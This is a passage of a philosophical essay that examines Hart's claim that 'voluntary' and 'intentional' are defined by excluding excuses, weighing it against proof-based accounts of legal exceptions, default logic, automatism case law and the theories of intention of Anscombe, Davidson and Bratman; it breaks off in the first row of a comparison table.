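Because Hart insists that excuses are varied, one might also object that a string of unrelated negatives is not a proper definition. Yet people use such definitions without difficulty. A blood bank might accept anyone who has not had a tattoo recently, is not underweight and has not just returned from a region with malaria. These conditions define "eligible donor" well enough, although no single bodily state makes people eligible.

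The variety of excuses doesn't prevent us from converting them into a set of conditions, though it may prevent the further step from those conditions to one positive element behind them. Even if Hart is right that no single psychological element is missing in every excused case, there could still be a complete list of excuses.

The blood bank's three conditions do share a purpose, since each protects the donor or the patient, but conditions can share a purpose without having an element in common. Hart's later explanation of excuses likewise identifies a shared purpose, which is to let people's choices determine what happens to them.

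There is also a limit to what the negative form of the conditions can show because, as Duarte d'Almeida points out, both the facts a court requires and the facts that defeat a claim can be positive or negative. To convict someone of rape, a court has to establish the negative fact that the victim did not consent, while self-defence is a positive fact that defeats a murder charge. He thinks the difference between required and defeating facts lies in what has to be proved.

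### Who has to prove what

In *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions* (2013), Duarte d'Almeida defines an exception to a type of decision as a fact that meets two conditions. Establishing the fact is enough to make the decision incorrect, and the decision can be correct without anyone having established the fact's absence. Self-defence meets both conditions for a murder conviction. Consent does not meet the second condition for a rape conviction, because the court has to establish that there was no consent.

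According to Kotsoglou, the book turns this into a rule. Let P stand for all the facts that the party bringing the case must prove, and D for any of the admissible exceptions. If P is proved and D is not, the court is correct to decide for that party. Failing to prove D is different from proving that D is false, since a trial may leave it unresolved whether D is true.

Replacing "unless D" with "and the prosecution has proved that not D" changes the law, and the difference is large even with three defences. Each defence may end the trial proved, disproved or unresolved, so there are 27 possible outcomes. If the prosecution had to disprove all three defences, a court could convict in only one of those outcomes. Under Duarte d'Almeida's rule, it could convict in the eight where no defence has been proved.

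The rule needs some adjustment for actual courts. In English law, for example, once the defendant has produced evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it. To convict, the court must then establish that there was no duress, so duress fits the definition of an exception only until someone raises it.

The definition also separates pleas that Hart grouped together. When a crime requires intention, the prosecution must rule out accident from the start, so accident is not an exception in Duarte d'Almeida's sense. Self-defence and duress are exceptions, at least until somebody raises them. On this account, criminal courts treat intention much as we would expect if the element view were correct, and Hart's comparison with contract fits only some of the defences.

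The proof-based account partly supports Hart against the conversion objection. It shows that a defence is not just the denial of one more fact that the claimant must prove. But "P is proved, and neither D1 nor D2 nor D3 is proved" is itself a set of conditions for a correct decision, so defences can still be converted into negative conditions, now about what has been proved.

Duarte d'Almeida criticises Hart for treating defeasibility as a feature of concepts, when the judge's task is to reach a decision. If he is right, we can learn nothing from defeasibility alone about what "voluntary" or "intentional" means. Suppose the dinner guest spilled the wine because somebody pushed her, but nobody saw the push. Her host may be entitled to conclude that she spilled it on purpose, since she cannot prove otherwise. He would still be wrong, and if a film of the evening turned up, he would say that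 she had never done it on purpose, not that she had done it on purpose until the film appeared.

Kotsoglou objects to applying this contrast between truth and proof to courts, arguing that defendants are convicted because the people who decide the facts are convinced, not because they are guilty. That explains why convictions occur, but an appeal court that frees a man after new evidence emerges still thinks he was innocent on the day of his trial.

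### Drawing a conclusion and withdrawing it

Another way to resist the conversion does not depend on courts. In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for reasoning of the form "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume ...". In his standard example, we know only that Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety can fly. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, although we still believe that Tweety is a bird.

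Smith's case fits the same pattern. The default rule is that if his arm struck the woman, and nothing we know rules out that he hit her intentionally, we may conclude that he did. The strict rule is that a blow is not intentional if it was an accident, if he mistook her for something else, or if somebody moved his arm. The table compares these two rules with the definition that the conversion produced.

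| What the onlookers know | Conclusion from the default rule | Conclusion from the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's arm struck her | He hit her intentionally | None yet |
| His arm struck her, and she had walked into the way of his hammer by accident | He did not hit her intentionally | He did not hit her intentionally |
| His arm struck her, and it was neither accident, mistake nor force | He hit her intentionally | He hit her intentionally |

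The default rule and the definition agree whenever the onlookers know everything relevant. They differ in the first row, where the definition allows no conclusion until somebody has ruled out all three defeating conditions. Under the default rule, onlookers who move from the first row to the second lose a conclusion by learning something new, even though they give up nothing they knew. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more.

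The objection is right that "unless" and "and not" can pick out the same acts as intentional, but wrong if it implies that they are interchangeable in reasoning. People have to judge one another on incomplete information, and they usually decide that somebody hit them on purpose without first ruling out hypnosis.

Duarte d'Almeida distinguishes this from ordinary fallibility. The onlookers were wrong about what they saw if they discover that the arm was Jones's, not Smith's. But if they discover that she walked into the hammer, they saw correctly and only their conclusion no longer holds.

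One of Hart's reasons for believing in ascription was that onlookers withdraw "he did it" although what they saw has not changed. This reason fails because we withdraw "Tweety can fly" in the same way, and nobody thinks we were ascribing responsibility to Tweety.

The Tweety example also makes it harder to argue from defeasibility to the exclusion view. We assume that Tweety the bird can fly until we learn that Tweety is a penguin, but "can fly" names an ability that depends on wings and muscles, not the absence of exceptions such as being a penguin or an ostrich. Similarly, "intentional" could name something in the person who struck a blow even if people assume the blow was intentional until they hear an excuse.

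Gardner offers a way to build the default into the concept. He thinks that being able to explain oneself is a "defeasibly necessary condition" of being human. Some human beings lack the ability, but anyone who did not see them as exceptions, however common they were, would not fully grasp what a human being is. He distinguishes this from a rule about what to presume. He thinks that law defeasibly creates moral obligations, for example, but that this is no reason to presume it has done so in a given case. Hart could similarly say that people who do not see accidents as departures from the normal case have not understood the concept of action. A plain list of conditions leaves this out because it gives every condition the same status. But Gardner's normal case is a positive ability, so his idea suits the element view at least as well.

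Loui concludes that the history of Hart's essay does not justify dismissing defeasibility, which he says the essay's critics have uniformly found its most agreeable part. Some of them wanted a better account of defeasibility, modeled on a game in which meaning depends on the moves people may make against each other. He thinks later work on logics of defeasible reasoning has largely supplied one. He also considers Hart's claim that ascribing an act implies responsibility less mistaken than some have supposed. The success of these logics shows that defeasible reasoning can follow exact rules, but it leaves open what the conclusions of such reasoning are about.

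### Which of Hart's claims the objections reach

Geach, Pitcher and Feinberg seriously weaken the claim that "he did it" is primarily an ascription of responsibility. Too many acts raise no question of responsibility, and the words keep their meaning even when nobody is ascribing responsibility. A defender of Hart can still say that people often use the sentence to accuse someone, but that claim is much weaker, and Geach can accept it.

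The conversion objection counts against the claim that a defeasible concept cannot have necessary and sufficient conditions. That claim is false when the list of defeating conditions is complete and may be true when the list is open, but because of that openness rather than the word "unless". The objection does not refute Hart's observation that people conclude that such a concept applies before they have excluded every defence, and default logic makes this observation precise.

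None of these objections, including the argument about "if" clauses and the rearrangement of "unless", addresses Hart's claim that the excuses are too varied to all show that one psychological element was missing. That claim matters most to the exclusion view. To refute it, someone would have to find such an element and describe it without mentioning excuses.

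## Voluntariness as an element of action

The oldest candidate for the element that makes a bodily movement a voluntary act is an act of will, or volition. On this theory, a volition moves a woman's arm when she reaches for the salt, but something else moves it when it jerks in a spasm. Hart said that nobody could find such an element. If volitions exist, he was wrong, since we could say that one had occurred without mentioning accidents, threats or any other excuse.

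### Acts of will

Nineteenth-century writers often included volitions in the definition of action. For John Stuart Mill, an action consisted of a volition followed by its effect. The jurist John Austin (not J. L. Austin, who wrote *A Plea for Excuses*) defined an act as a bodily movement that follows a volition. Lawyers adopted the idea, and Michael Corrado, in *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* (1994), calls it the traditional view in the common law.

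Ryle thought that volitions were a myth. He pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* that people never report having performed several easy acts of will and a couple of difficult ones before lunch. His best-known argument against them is a regress:

1. A movement is voluntary only if a volition causes it.
2. A volition is itself an act, so it must be either voluntary or not.
3. If it is voluntary, another volition must cause it, a third must cause that one, and so on without end.
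4. If it is not voluntary, it cannot make the movement voluntary.
5. Therefore, volitions do not explain what makes a movement voluntary.

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore revived volitions in *Act and Crime* (1993) and answered Ryle by rejecting premise 2. For Moore, a volition is a state of mind rather than something people do. It is a simple intention to move the body in some way, which puts a larger plan into effect. The woman plans to get the salt, and her volition turns that plan into a movement of her arm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the volition itself was voluntary. Premise 4 is also doubtful. A coin is genuine if the mint struck it, but it doesn't follow that the mint itself came from a mint.

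This seems to stop the regress, but it is hard to say what volitions are intentions to do. Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, notes that people tie their laces or talk with little or no conscious idea of the precise movements involved. If a volition has to be an intention to make those movements, people often tie their laces without one, though they surely tie them voluntarily. Defining volitions as whatever most directly causes what people take themselves to be doing could avoid this problem. But *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* (2009) compares that definition to the explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power".

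It is also unclear how much the volition itself contributes to making a movement voluntary. Suppose an intention to raise her arm popped into the woman's head, unconnected with anything she wanted or planned. We would hesitate to say that she had raised her arm voluntarily, even if the intention caused the movement. The connection with what she wants or plans seems to matter more than an extra mental state, and Hart had already tried to explain voluntary movement by such a connection.

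### Hart's later account of movement

In "Acts of Will and Responsibility", a lecture published in 1960, Hart criticised John Austin's version of the theory, which treats a volition as a desire to contract one's muscles. Few people who kick a ball could say which muscles they use, so it is odd to say they desire to contract them. The theory also does not fit omissions, which need not involve any muscular contraction for a volition to cause, as when a lifeguard sits and watches a swimmer drown. According to Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart accepted that the criminal law needs to distinguish the voluntary from the involuntary, but denied that a special mental state such as a volition marks the difference.

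Hart's own proposal is that spasms, reflexes and the movements of unconscious people differ from voluntary movements because they are not part of anything the person takes himself to be doing. Suppose a waiter is carrying a tray across a restaurant when his arm suddenly jerks and soup lands on a customer. Until then, his arm movements were part of something he took himself to be doing, which was carrying soup to a table. The jerk was not part of that, or of anything else he took himself to be doing.

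Hart thereby concedes a positive criterion, at least for bodily movements. He explains why the jerk is involuntary by saying what it lacks, and we can understand what it lacks without consulting a list of spasms and reflexes. The criterion also contradicts his 1949 claim that no psychological element turns a movement into an action, because what the waiter takes himself to be doing is a fact about the waiter's mind. Hart could reply that he has described a relation between a movement and a plan, not an inner event before the movement. That distinguishes his view from John Austin's, but on an element view the element can be a relation as well as an event.

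The concession does not extend to the rest of Hart's list of excuses. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint moves his hand as part of something he takes himself to be doing, as Finney did when he reached for the wrong tap. Acts done under threat or by mistake therefore meet Hart's criterion, although he had earlier said that "voluntary" rules out threats and mistakes too.

Even for movements, the criterion gives doubtful results. A student who jiggles her foot during a lecture may not take herself to be doing anything with it, yet she can stop as soon as someone asks, which makes the jiggling unlike a spasm. Sleepwalkers raise the opposite problem. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought it could be perfectly appropriate to describe a sleeping person as acting for a purpose. A sleepwalker who fills a kettle moves his arms just as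 the task requires. If his movements are involuntary, it must be because he is unaware of what he is doing, since the movements do fit together. Hart's phrase "takes himself to be doing" covers both awareness and fit, although one can occur without the other.

### The Model Penal Code's list

The criminal law offers a practical test of whether anything unites the various kinds of involuntary movement, because legislators have had to write definitions for courts to apply. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drew up in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, makes nobody guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act or an omission to do something they were physically capable of doing. It does not say directly what a voluntary act is. Instead, section 2.01 lists what is not one:

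- a reflex or convulsion
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any bodily movement which "otherwise is not a product of the effort or determination of the actor", whether the effort is conscious or habitual

The first three entries look like an exclusion view in statutory form. The word "otherwise" in the last entry suggests that it does more than catch whatever the drafters had forgotten, and that reflexes, sleep and hypnosis are on the list because they too fail to produce movements by the actor's own effort or determination. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201* takes this reading. Hawaii's code defines a voluntary act generally, by the defendant's effort and determination, and the commentary says that this definition is meant to exclude everything on the list. *Action and Agency in the Criminal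 Law* is more cautious, and treats saying what unifies the conditions as a challenge for theorists.

The clause helps with new cases. Suppose a doctor's electrode makes a patient's leg kick a nurse. The patient is awake and not hypnotised, and it is debatable whether the kick is a reflex or a convulsion. With only the first three entries, a court would have to interpret one of them more broadly or add a fourth. With the residual clause, it can rule directly that the kick was not voluntary, because the patient's effort or determination did not produce it.

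Sleep and hypnosis are harder to bring under the clause. A sleepwalker who drags a wardrobe across his bedroom is making an effort, and so is someone who carries a heavy suitcase upstairs because a hypnotist told her to. To exclude them, we have to say that the effort is not really their own. The sleepwalker's lack of consciousness is not enough to show this, because the clause counts habitual as well as conscious effort, so a driver who changes gear without thinking still acts voluntarily. The clause does not explain why the driver's unthinking movements are his own and the sleepwalker's are not.

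So the residual clause explains reflexes and convulsions well, but explains the other two entries only incompletely. That is a problem for anyone who wants one positive criterion, but less of a problem for someone who thinks that voluntary movement has several elements, such as control and consciousness, and that the list contains different ways of lacking them.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will. The Code states this positive test first, then gives spasms, acts during sleep and acts during some kinds of impaired consciousness as examples of involuntary conduct. It needs different wording for other cases. An omission is voluntary only if the person was capable of doing what he left undone, and a state of affairs, such as possessing something illegal, is voluntary only if he was capable of controlling it. The Attorney-General's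 Department's official guide to the Code, *4.2 Voluntariness*, tries to cover all these cases with the principle that involuntariness requires the absence of all capacity for choice. It adds that someone who gives in to a threat still has that capacity and must plead duress instead.

### Automatism

English lawyers discuss involuntary movement under the name "automatism". The leading authority is the House of Lords' *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty had strangled an eighteen-year-old, Josephine Fitzsimmons, and told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. His lawyers argued that an epileptic attack might have made him an automaton. Failing that, they argued that he had been too confused to intend murder, or that he was insane. The trial judge let the jury consider only insanity, which it rejected. The House of Lords upheld his conviction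 because the only evidence of automatism was evidence of a disease of the mind, which the law treated as a matter of insanity.

Lord Denning said that an act is involuntary if the muscles do it without any control by the mind, as in a spasm, or if the person is not conscious of what he is doing, as when he is concussed or sleepwalking. An act is not involuntary merely because the person cannot remember it, could not resist the impulse to do it, or did not intend it or foresee its consequences. Denning illustrated the last point with dangerous driving. A driver has no defence if he says he did not mean to drive dangerously, but he has one if he was unconscious at the wheel.

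This is much narrower than the idea Hart attached to "voluntary". His 1958 essay put unconsciousness on the same list as mistakes about consequences, whereas Denning counts the unconscious person's act as involuntary but not the mistaken person's. Denning's two headings are also hard to reduce to one, since a man in a spasm may be fully conscious but have no control over his arm, and a sleepwalker may have enough control to climb a ladder without being conscious of climbing it. Each lacks something we can describe positively, which again suggests two elements.

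According to the Australian guide, people in a state of automatism often behave purposefully, and a plea of automatism may succeed even when there is no reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to kill. If so, an act can be intentional but not voluntary even when nobody has threatened the agent. This position is at least coherent if "voluntary" and "intentional" name different things. Still, one might object that a sleepwalker does not really intend anything, and some earlier Australian judges thought that involuntary conduct could not be intentional.

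Part of *Bratty* concerns how voluntariness is proved. Lord Denning held that the Crown must prove that the act was voluntary, but may rely on a presumption that people have normal mental capacity until the defence produces evidence to the contrary. The defendant's word that he had a blackout is not enough. He will usually need medical evidence, or evidence of something like a severe blow to the head. Once he produces it, the Crown must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily.

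Rules about who must produce evidence on voluntariness can change while the meaning of "voluntary" stays much the same. The Australian guide says that defendants under the federal code need not produce evidence that their conduct was involuntary, yet the code and *Bratty* describe involuntary conduct in very similar terms.

Public safety also affects how courts classify these cases. Lord Denning compared two men, Charlson and Kemp, who had attacked family members with hammers for no apparent reason. The evidence suggested that Charlson might have had a brain tumour, and the jury acquitted him on the ground of automatism. Kemp had hardened arteries that interfered with the blood supply to his brain, and the jury found him guilty but insane, so that he could be detained. Denning approved of Kemp's verdict and doubted Charlson's, because he thought that anyone with a mental disorder that leads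 to violence and is likely to recur should be in hospital. He accepted, however, that Kemp's act was involuntary. Courts distinguish automatism from insanity partly to decide whom to release, so the distinction is poor evidence about what voluntariness is.

The same is true of rules about earlier fault. In *The Shifting Basis of Criminal Law*, Mewett asks whether the law should still excuse a sleepwalker who has attacked people several times, and suggests that he should take precautions before going to sleep. But blaming him for neglecting them does not make what he does in his sleep voluntary.

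### Hyman's separation of action from voluntariness

Legal definitions usually define voluntariness by how someone moves or fails to move. Hyman argues in *Three Fallacies about Action* that this is a mistake, because people can also undergo things voluntarily. Children are sometimes carried to bed or kissed goodnight voluntarily, and adults voluntarily have surgery, although someone else does the carrying, kissing or operating.

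Falling asleep is an awkward case for the theory that voluntary acts are caused by acts of will, or volitions. Two passengers on a night train might both fall asleep because they are tired, though one is happy to doze off and lets himself do so while the other struggles to stay awake. Only the first falls asleep voluntarily, but his sleep is caused by tiredness and not by an act of will. A defender of volitions could reply that he willed himself not to resist. But he may just not have bothered to resist, knowing that he could have stayed awake if he had chosen to.

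Hyman also thinks that much action is not voluntary. On his account, to act is to cause a change, so the sun acts when it melts butter and wasps act when they build a nest. Likewise, a man who pulls a blanket over himself in his sleep acts, but not voluntarily. By contrast, Lord Morris said in *Bratty* that a violent act by a sleepwalker could not really be considered the sleepwalker's act at all. Hyman's description seems better, since there is nobody else whose act it could be. Lord Morris was really trying to deny that the sleepwalker should answer for it.

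Hyman blames the long habit of equating action with voluntary action partly on the seventeenth-century belief that matter is inert. John Locke, for example, thought that a billiard ball that hits another only passes on motion it has received. He concluded that we get our idea of producing motion from moving our own bodies at will. Hyman replies that the first ball does produce motion in the second, even if it loses as much as the second gains. If producing motion meant adding to the total amount of motion in the world, human beings could not do it either.

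In *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, Hyman develops this into a general account of human agency, which he divides into several dimensions. Action belongs to the physical dimension, because to act is to cause change. Intention belongs to the psychological dimension, because it concerns what the agent wants and aims at. Voluntariness belongs to the ethical dimension, and Hyman defines it by the absence of the two conditions Aristotle excluded, ignorance and compulsion. On this account, we should not expect to learn what "voluntary" means by studying how bodies move or what goes on in people's minds when they move.

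The separation explains a good deal, but hiccups are a problem for the definition. A woman with hiccups knows that she is hiccuping, so her hiccuping is not due to ignorance. It is also not obvious that anything compels her, at least in the way a robber or a strong wind might. Hyman counts physical and psychological compulsion as well as moral compulsion, so he could say that her diaphragm compels her. But "compelled" would then mean little more than "unable to control it", and the list of exclusions would depend on the positive idea of control it was meant to replace.

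### Locke's locked room

Locke himself provides the best test of Hyman's definition. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he imagines that people carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see and talk to, and lock him in. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that his stay is voluntary, although he is not free to leave. He concludes that the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", not "necessary".

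Hyman's definition can be read as consistent with Locke's view that the man stays voluntarily, although the case seems at first to refute it because ignorance and compulsion are both present. The man does not know that the door is locked, and the lock would keep him in if he tried to go. But Hyman defines a voluntary act as one that the agent does not do *out of* ignorance or compulsion. The man stays to talk to his friend. He does not stay because he is ignorant of the lock, since he would be just as happy to stay if he knew about it, nor does he stay because of the lock itself, which he has never tried.

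Some of Hyman's remarks fit this reading less well. In *Three Fallacies about Action* he says that if we are compelled to do something and "cannot choose whether to do so or not", we do not do it voluntarily. He also describes the man who voluntarily falls asleep as knowing that he could avoid it. These remarks suggest that a voluntary act requires an alternative, which Locke's man does not have. One could reply that Locke's man still makes a choice, because he decides to stay, even though he could not have left if he had decided to. Staying voluntarily would then require him to make a choice but not to have an alternative.

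Suppose instead that the door is unlocked, but the man believes it is locked and sits down miserably to wait for rescue. He could walk out at any moment, yet he does not stay voluntarily, because only his mistake keeps him there. So being able to leave is neither necessary nor sufficient for staying voluntarily. Whether he stays voluntarily depends on whether ignorance or compulsion explains why he stays.

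The Australian code would classify Locke's original case differently. If it were an offence to be in the room after midnight, the man's presence would be a state of affairs, which is voluntary under the code only if he could control it. He was asleep when he arrived and could not have left, so his presence would not be voluntary in the legal sense, however much he enjoyed it. The code's test is whether he could have avoided being there, which bears on whether it is fair to punish him, while Locke uses "voluntary" to mean that he is there willingly. Because the word serves a different purpose in each, it would be unhelpful to ask which is right about its meaning.

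### Control of the body and freedom from pressure

These disagreements are easier to understand if "voluntary" can mean two things. One is control, which someone loses in a spasm. The other is freedom from pressure and ignorance, which someone lacks when handing over a wallet at knifepoint. The table shows how a person can have one without the other.

| Case | Is it within the person's control? | Is it free from ignorance and compulsion, on Hyman's definition? |
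|---|---|---|
| The waiter's arm jerks | No | Only if a spasm is not a kind of compulsion |
| A man hands over his wallet at knifepoint | Yes | No |
| A walker treads on an ant he has not seen | The step is, but he does not know of the ant | The step is, but killing the ant is not |
| Locke's man stays with his friend | No, because he could not leave | Yes |

Ordinary English partly marks the difference. Hyman observes that people mostly use "involuntary" for thoughts and bodily changes that a person cannot control, so a conscript joins the army neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Hart's general test for when punishment is fair, which Gardner quotes, makes a similar division by requiring that people had both the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. A man in a spasm lacks the capacity to keep his arm still, while a man at knifepoint has the capacity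 to keep his wallet but perhaps not a fair opportunity.

The element view suits control better. Control is an ability that people have to different degrees, and doctors can investigate it without asking whether anyone has an excuse. A list of ways control can fail does not explain why each item belongs on it, which is why the *Model Penal Code* added a clause about effort and determination, and why Hart had to say what a spasm lacks. There may well be more than one element, since consciousness and control can fail separately, but we understand each failure by understanding what consciousness or control is.

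Freedom from pressure suits the exclusion view better, because the obvious candidates for a positive feature that makes an act voluntary do not work. The man at knifepoint knows what he is doing, controls his hand and moves it for a purpose, so none of those features distinguishes him from someone who gives money to a friend. A voluntary act does not require an acceptable alternative, since Locke's man stays in the locked room voluntarily although he cannot leave. It also does not require that the agent would want to do the thing without the pressure. People have teeth pulled only because they are in pain, and most of them go to the dentist voluntarily.

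The exclusion view also has to explain which pressures belong on the list, as the toothache example shows. A robber's threat belongs there and an ordinary toothache does not, even if the toothache is more unpleasant than what the robber threatens. This is easier to accept if Hyman is right that voluntariness is an ethical notion, since we would then expect the answer to depend partly on what people may fairly demand of one another. But it means that the list is not just a list of psychological conditions.

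An exclusion view of this second notion still needs one positive background condition. The sofa in Locke's room also stays there without a mistake or a threat keeping it there, but it does not stay voluntarily. The definition therefore has to be restricted to beings that can be willing or unwilling. This restriction determines what sort of thing can stay in a room voluntarily, but not what we add when we say that this man did.

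## Intention as an element of action

Intention is a harder case for the exclusion view than voluntariness, because people can have an intention before they have done anything. Suppose a woman intends to go to Glasgow tomorrow but has not yet bought a ticket. She already has the intention, even though there is no act yet to excuse.

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, calls this a bare intention and, following Hart, distinguishes it from two other uses of the word. When the woman buys her ticket, she buys it intentionally. If she then travels to Glasgow to see her aunt, seeing her aunt is her further intention in travelling. These can occur separately. She may intend to go and never start, or kick a stone along the platform intentionally but with no further aim.

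English criminal law considers whether an act was intentional and what further intention the person had in doing it, but it does not punish bare intentions. Someone who intentionally scratches another person's car commits criminal damage. Someone who enters a building as a trespasser with the further intention of stealing commits burglary, even if an alarm drives him away before he touches anything.

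Philosophers disagree about which use of "intention" to explain first. Elizabeth Anscombe began with intentional action, Donald Davidson with the reasons that explain it, and Michael Bratman with plans for the future.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In this sense, the question asks for the agent's reason for acting, not for evidence that the act is taking place.

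Anscombe's main example is a man working the handle of a pump. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is pumping water. If asked why he is pumping, he can say that he is filling the tank that supplies a house, and if asked why he is doing that, he can say that someone has poisoned the water and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a further description of what he is doing, and he acts intentionally under all of them. The pump also clicks out a rhythm, but if someone asks why he is beating it, he may say that he hadn't noticed. The question then does not apply, and he is not beating the rhythm intentionally.

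He could also reject the question by saying that he knew about the rhythm only because he heard it, or that his arm was moving involuntarily. But if he says he is doing something for no particular reason, he has answered the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money he has in his pocket.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. The man at the pump does not have to watch his arm to find out that he is pumping. She compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective should correct his list. But if the shopper had "butter" on his own list, the mistake is in what he bought. Someone's knowledge of what he is doing is like the shopper's list, because the act is supposed to match it.

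Anscombe's account is better read as a version of the element view than as an exclusion theory. The element is the way an agent's reasons fit together with what he is doing, not an event in his mind beforehand. An exclusion theorist might still claim the account by saying that an act is intentional unless the agent was unaware of it, knew of it only by observation, or moved involuntarily. Anscombe gives this reading some support, since she denied that "intentional" names an extra feature that accompanies a movement. But these three conditions matter to her because each shows that the agent was not acting for a reason, and we can describe people's reasons without mentioning excuses. For example, a man who pumps clean water for his own bath has reasons, though nobody expects an excuse from him.

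### Hampshire and Hart on deciding

A year later, Hart co-wrote a paper that gave a similar account. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) argue that people can be certain of their own present and future voluntary actions without relying on evidence. They think this kind of certainty is necessarily connected with deciding to do something, intending to do it and doing it intentionally.

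If the woman says she is going to Glasgow tomorrow and a friend asks why, she will talk about her aunt rather than offer evidence about her past behaviour. A gambler who says "I'll be back at the casino by Friday, because I always am" does offer such evidence. Hampshire and Hart think that someone who can only predict his own act in this way implies that it will be to some degree involuntary.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) develops the same contrast. A father playing chess with his daughter can ask whether he will lose and answer by looking at the board. He can also ask whether to lose and answer by considering how much she would enjoy winning. Both answers give him a view of his future, but only the first rests on evidence of what is likely.

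The 1958 article contradicts Hart's earlier claim that the mental element in crime is nothing more than the absence of various defences, because certainty of this kind is a positive feature of the agent. Yet in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, from the same year, Hart still explained "voluntary" by exclusion. He may by then have thought that "voluntary" and "intentional" need different treatment. But the two are not entirely separate, since the actions he and Hampshire thought people could be certain of in this way are voluntary ones.

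Davidson supplied the standard counterexample to the view that an agent always knows what he is doing intentionally. A man types hard to make ten carbon copies at once but doubts that the bottom sheets will be legible. If he succeeds through his own effort and skill, he surely makes ten copies intentionally, although he was never certain that he was doing so. Anscombe, Hampshire and Hart could reply that he knew without observation that he was typing and trying to make ten copies. This reply seems right, but it weakens their account, which then requires only that the agent know what he is doing under some description.

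### Davidson and the climber

Davidson's early account, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), explains intentional action by its causes. An agent acts for a reason when he desires or otherwise favours a kind of act and believes that what he is doing is of that kind, and the attitude and the belief together cause him to do it.

The causal requirement explains the difference between having a reason to act and acting for that reason. Suppose a woman would like to annoy her neighbour and knows that her drumming annoys him, but she drums only to prepare for a concert tomorrow. Her wish to annoy him gives her a reason to drum, but she is not acting on it. It is hard to say what distinguishes this reason from the one she does act on, except that only her wish to prepare for the concert causes her to drum.

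But a desire and a belief can cause an act in the wrong way. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused what would have satisfied the desire, yet he did not let go intentionally.

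So an intentional act must have the right kind of cause. It is not enough for the climber to first form an intention to let go, because he might decide to let go in a minute and be so horrified by his decision that his hand opens at once. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right kind of cause is.

If nobody can say what "in the right way" means, a defender of the exclusion view could argue that it means only that nothing went wrong between the reason and the movement, and that the list of things that can go wrong may have no end. But even then most of the account would remain positive, because the agent must have a desire and a belief before anything can go wrong between them and the act. It is also fairly clear that the climber lacked the necessary control over his hand. Someone who intentionally lets go of a rope opens his fingers as far as he needs to and would adjust them if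 the rope snagged.

### Bratman's plans

In his early account, Davidson says little about a woman who intends to go to Glasgow but has not yet bought her ticket. Bratman (1984) starts with such cases in *Two Faces of Intention*. He thinks that intentions are distinctive states of mind, not combinations of desires and beliefs, because they serve as parts of plans. Once the woman has decided to go to Glasgow, she works out how to get there and turns down an invitation to lunch in London.

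Plans can coordinate what people do only if it is possible to carry them all out. Bratman therefore holds that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. Her desires need not be. She can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that she cannot do both, without being irrational, but she would be open to criticism if she intended to do both.

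Some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, have made the stronger claim that anyone who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. Bratman doubts this. He may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home, though he knows that once on his bicycle he will probably go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He still plans to stop, even though he does not believe that he will.

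Bratman's best-known argument is against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do that very thing. *Contrastive Intentions* notes that many people find this view obvious. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player with two video games. She guides a missile towards target 1 with one hand and a missile towards target 2 with the other. She knows that the games are linked, so that if both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. There is a prize for hitting either target. Both games are difficult, and she reasonably decides that she has a better chance of winning the prize if she tries for both targets. She hits target 1 through her skill.

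1. She hit target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she intended to hit target 1.
3. She was trying just as hard and in the same way to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that too.
4. She knew she could not hit both, so she would have been irrational to intend to hit each of them.
5. She was not irrational.
6. Therefore, the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View could deny premise 1 and say that all she did intentionally was hit one or the other of the two targets. Bratman replies that this description is too weak, because she watched target 1, adjusted her aim to it and stopped when she saw that she had hit it. He would accept the description for someone who fires a single shot at two targets standing close together.

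Premise 4 is perhaps more open to challenge. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) contends that the argument fails, and questions a common principle about when it is rational to form intentions. But it also holds that the Simple View is probably false for other reasons.

If Bratman is right, the player had a different intention, which may have been to try to hit each target, or to hit target 1 if she could. He suggests that a person does something intentionally if she wants to do it, therefore intends to try, and then succeeds through her skill in the way she was trying to. This would rule out the climber, who was not trying to let go. But Bratman adds that success must depend on her skill "in an appropriate way", so Davidson's difficulty partly remains.

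### Whether these are one element

The accounts identify different features, which do not always occur together. The table includes another of Bratman's examples, in which a runner enters a marathon knowing that he will wear out a pair of heirloom shoes. He notices this happening as he runs, but wearing out the shoes is not why he runs.

| Case | Does the agent know of it without observation? | Do a desire for it and a matching belief cause it? | Does the agent intend that very thing? | Is it intentional? |
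|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climber's grip loosens | No | Yes, but in the wrong way | No | No |
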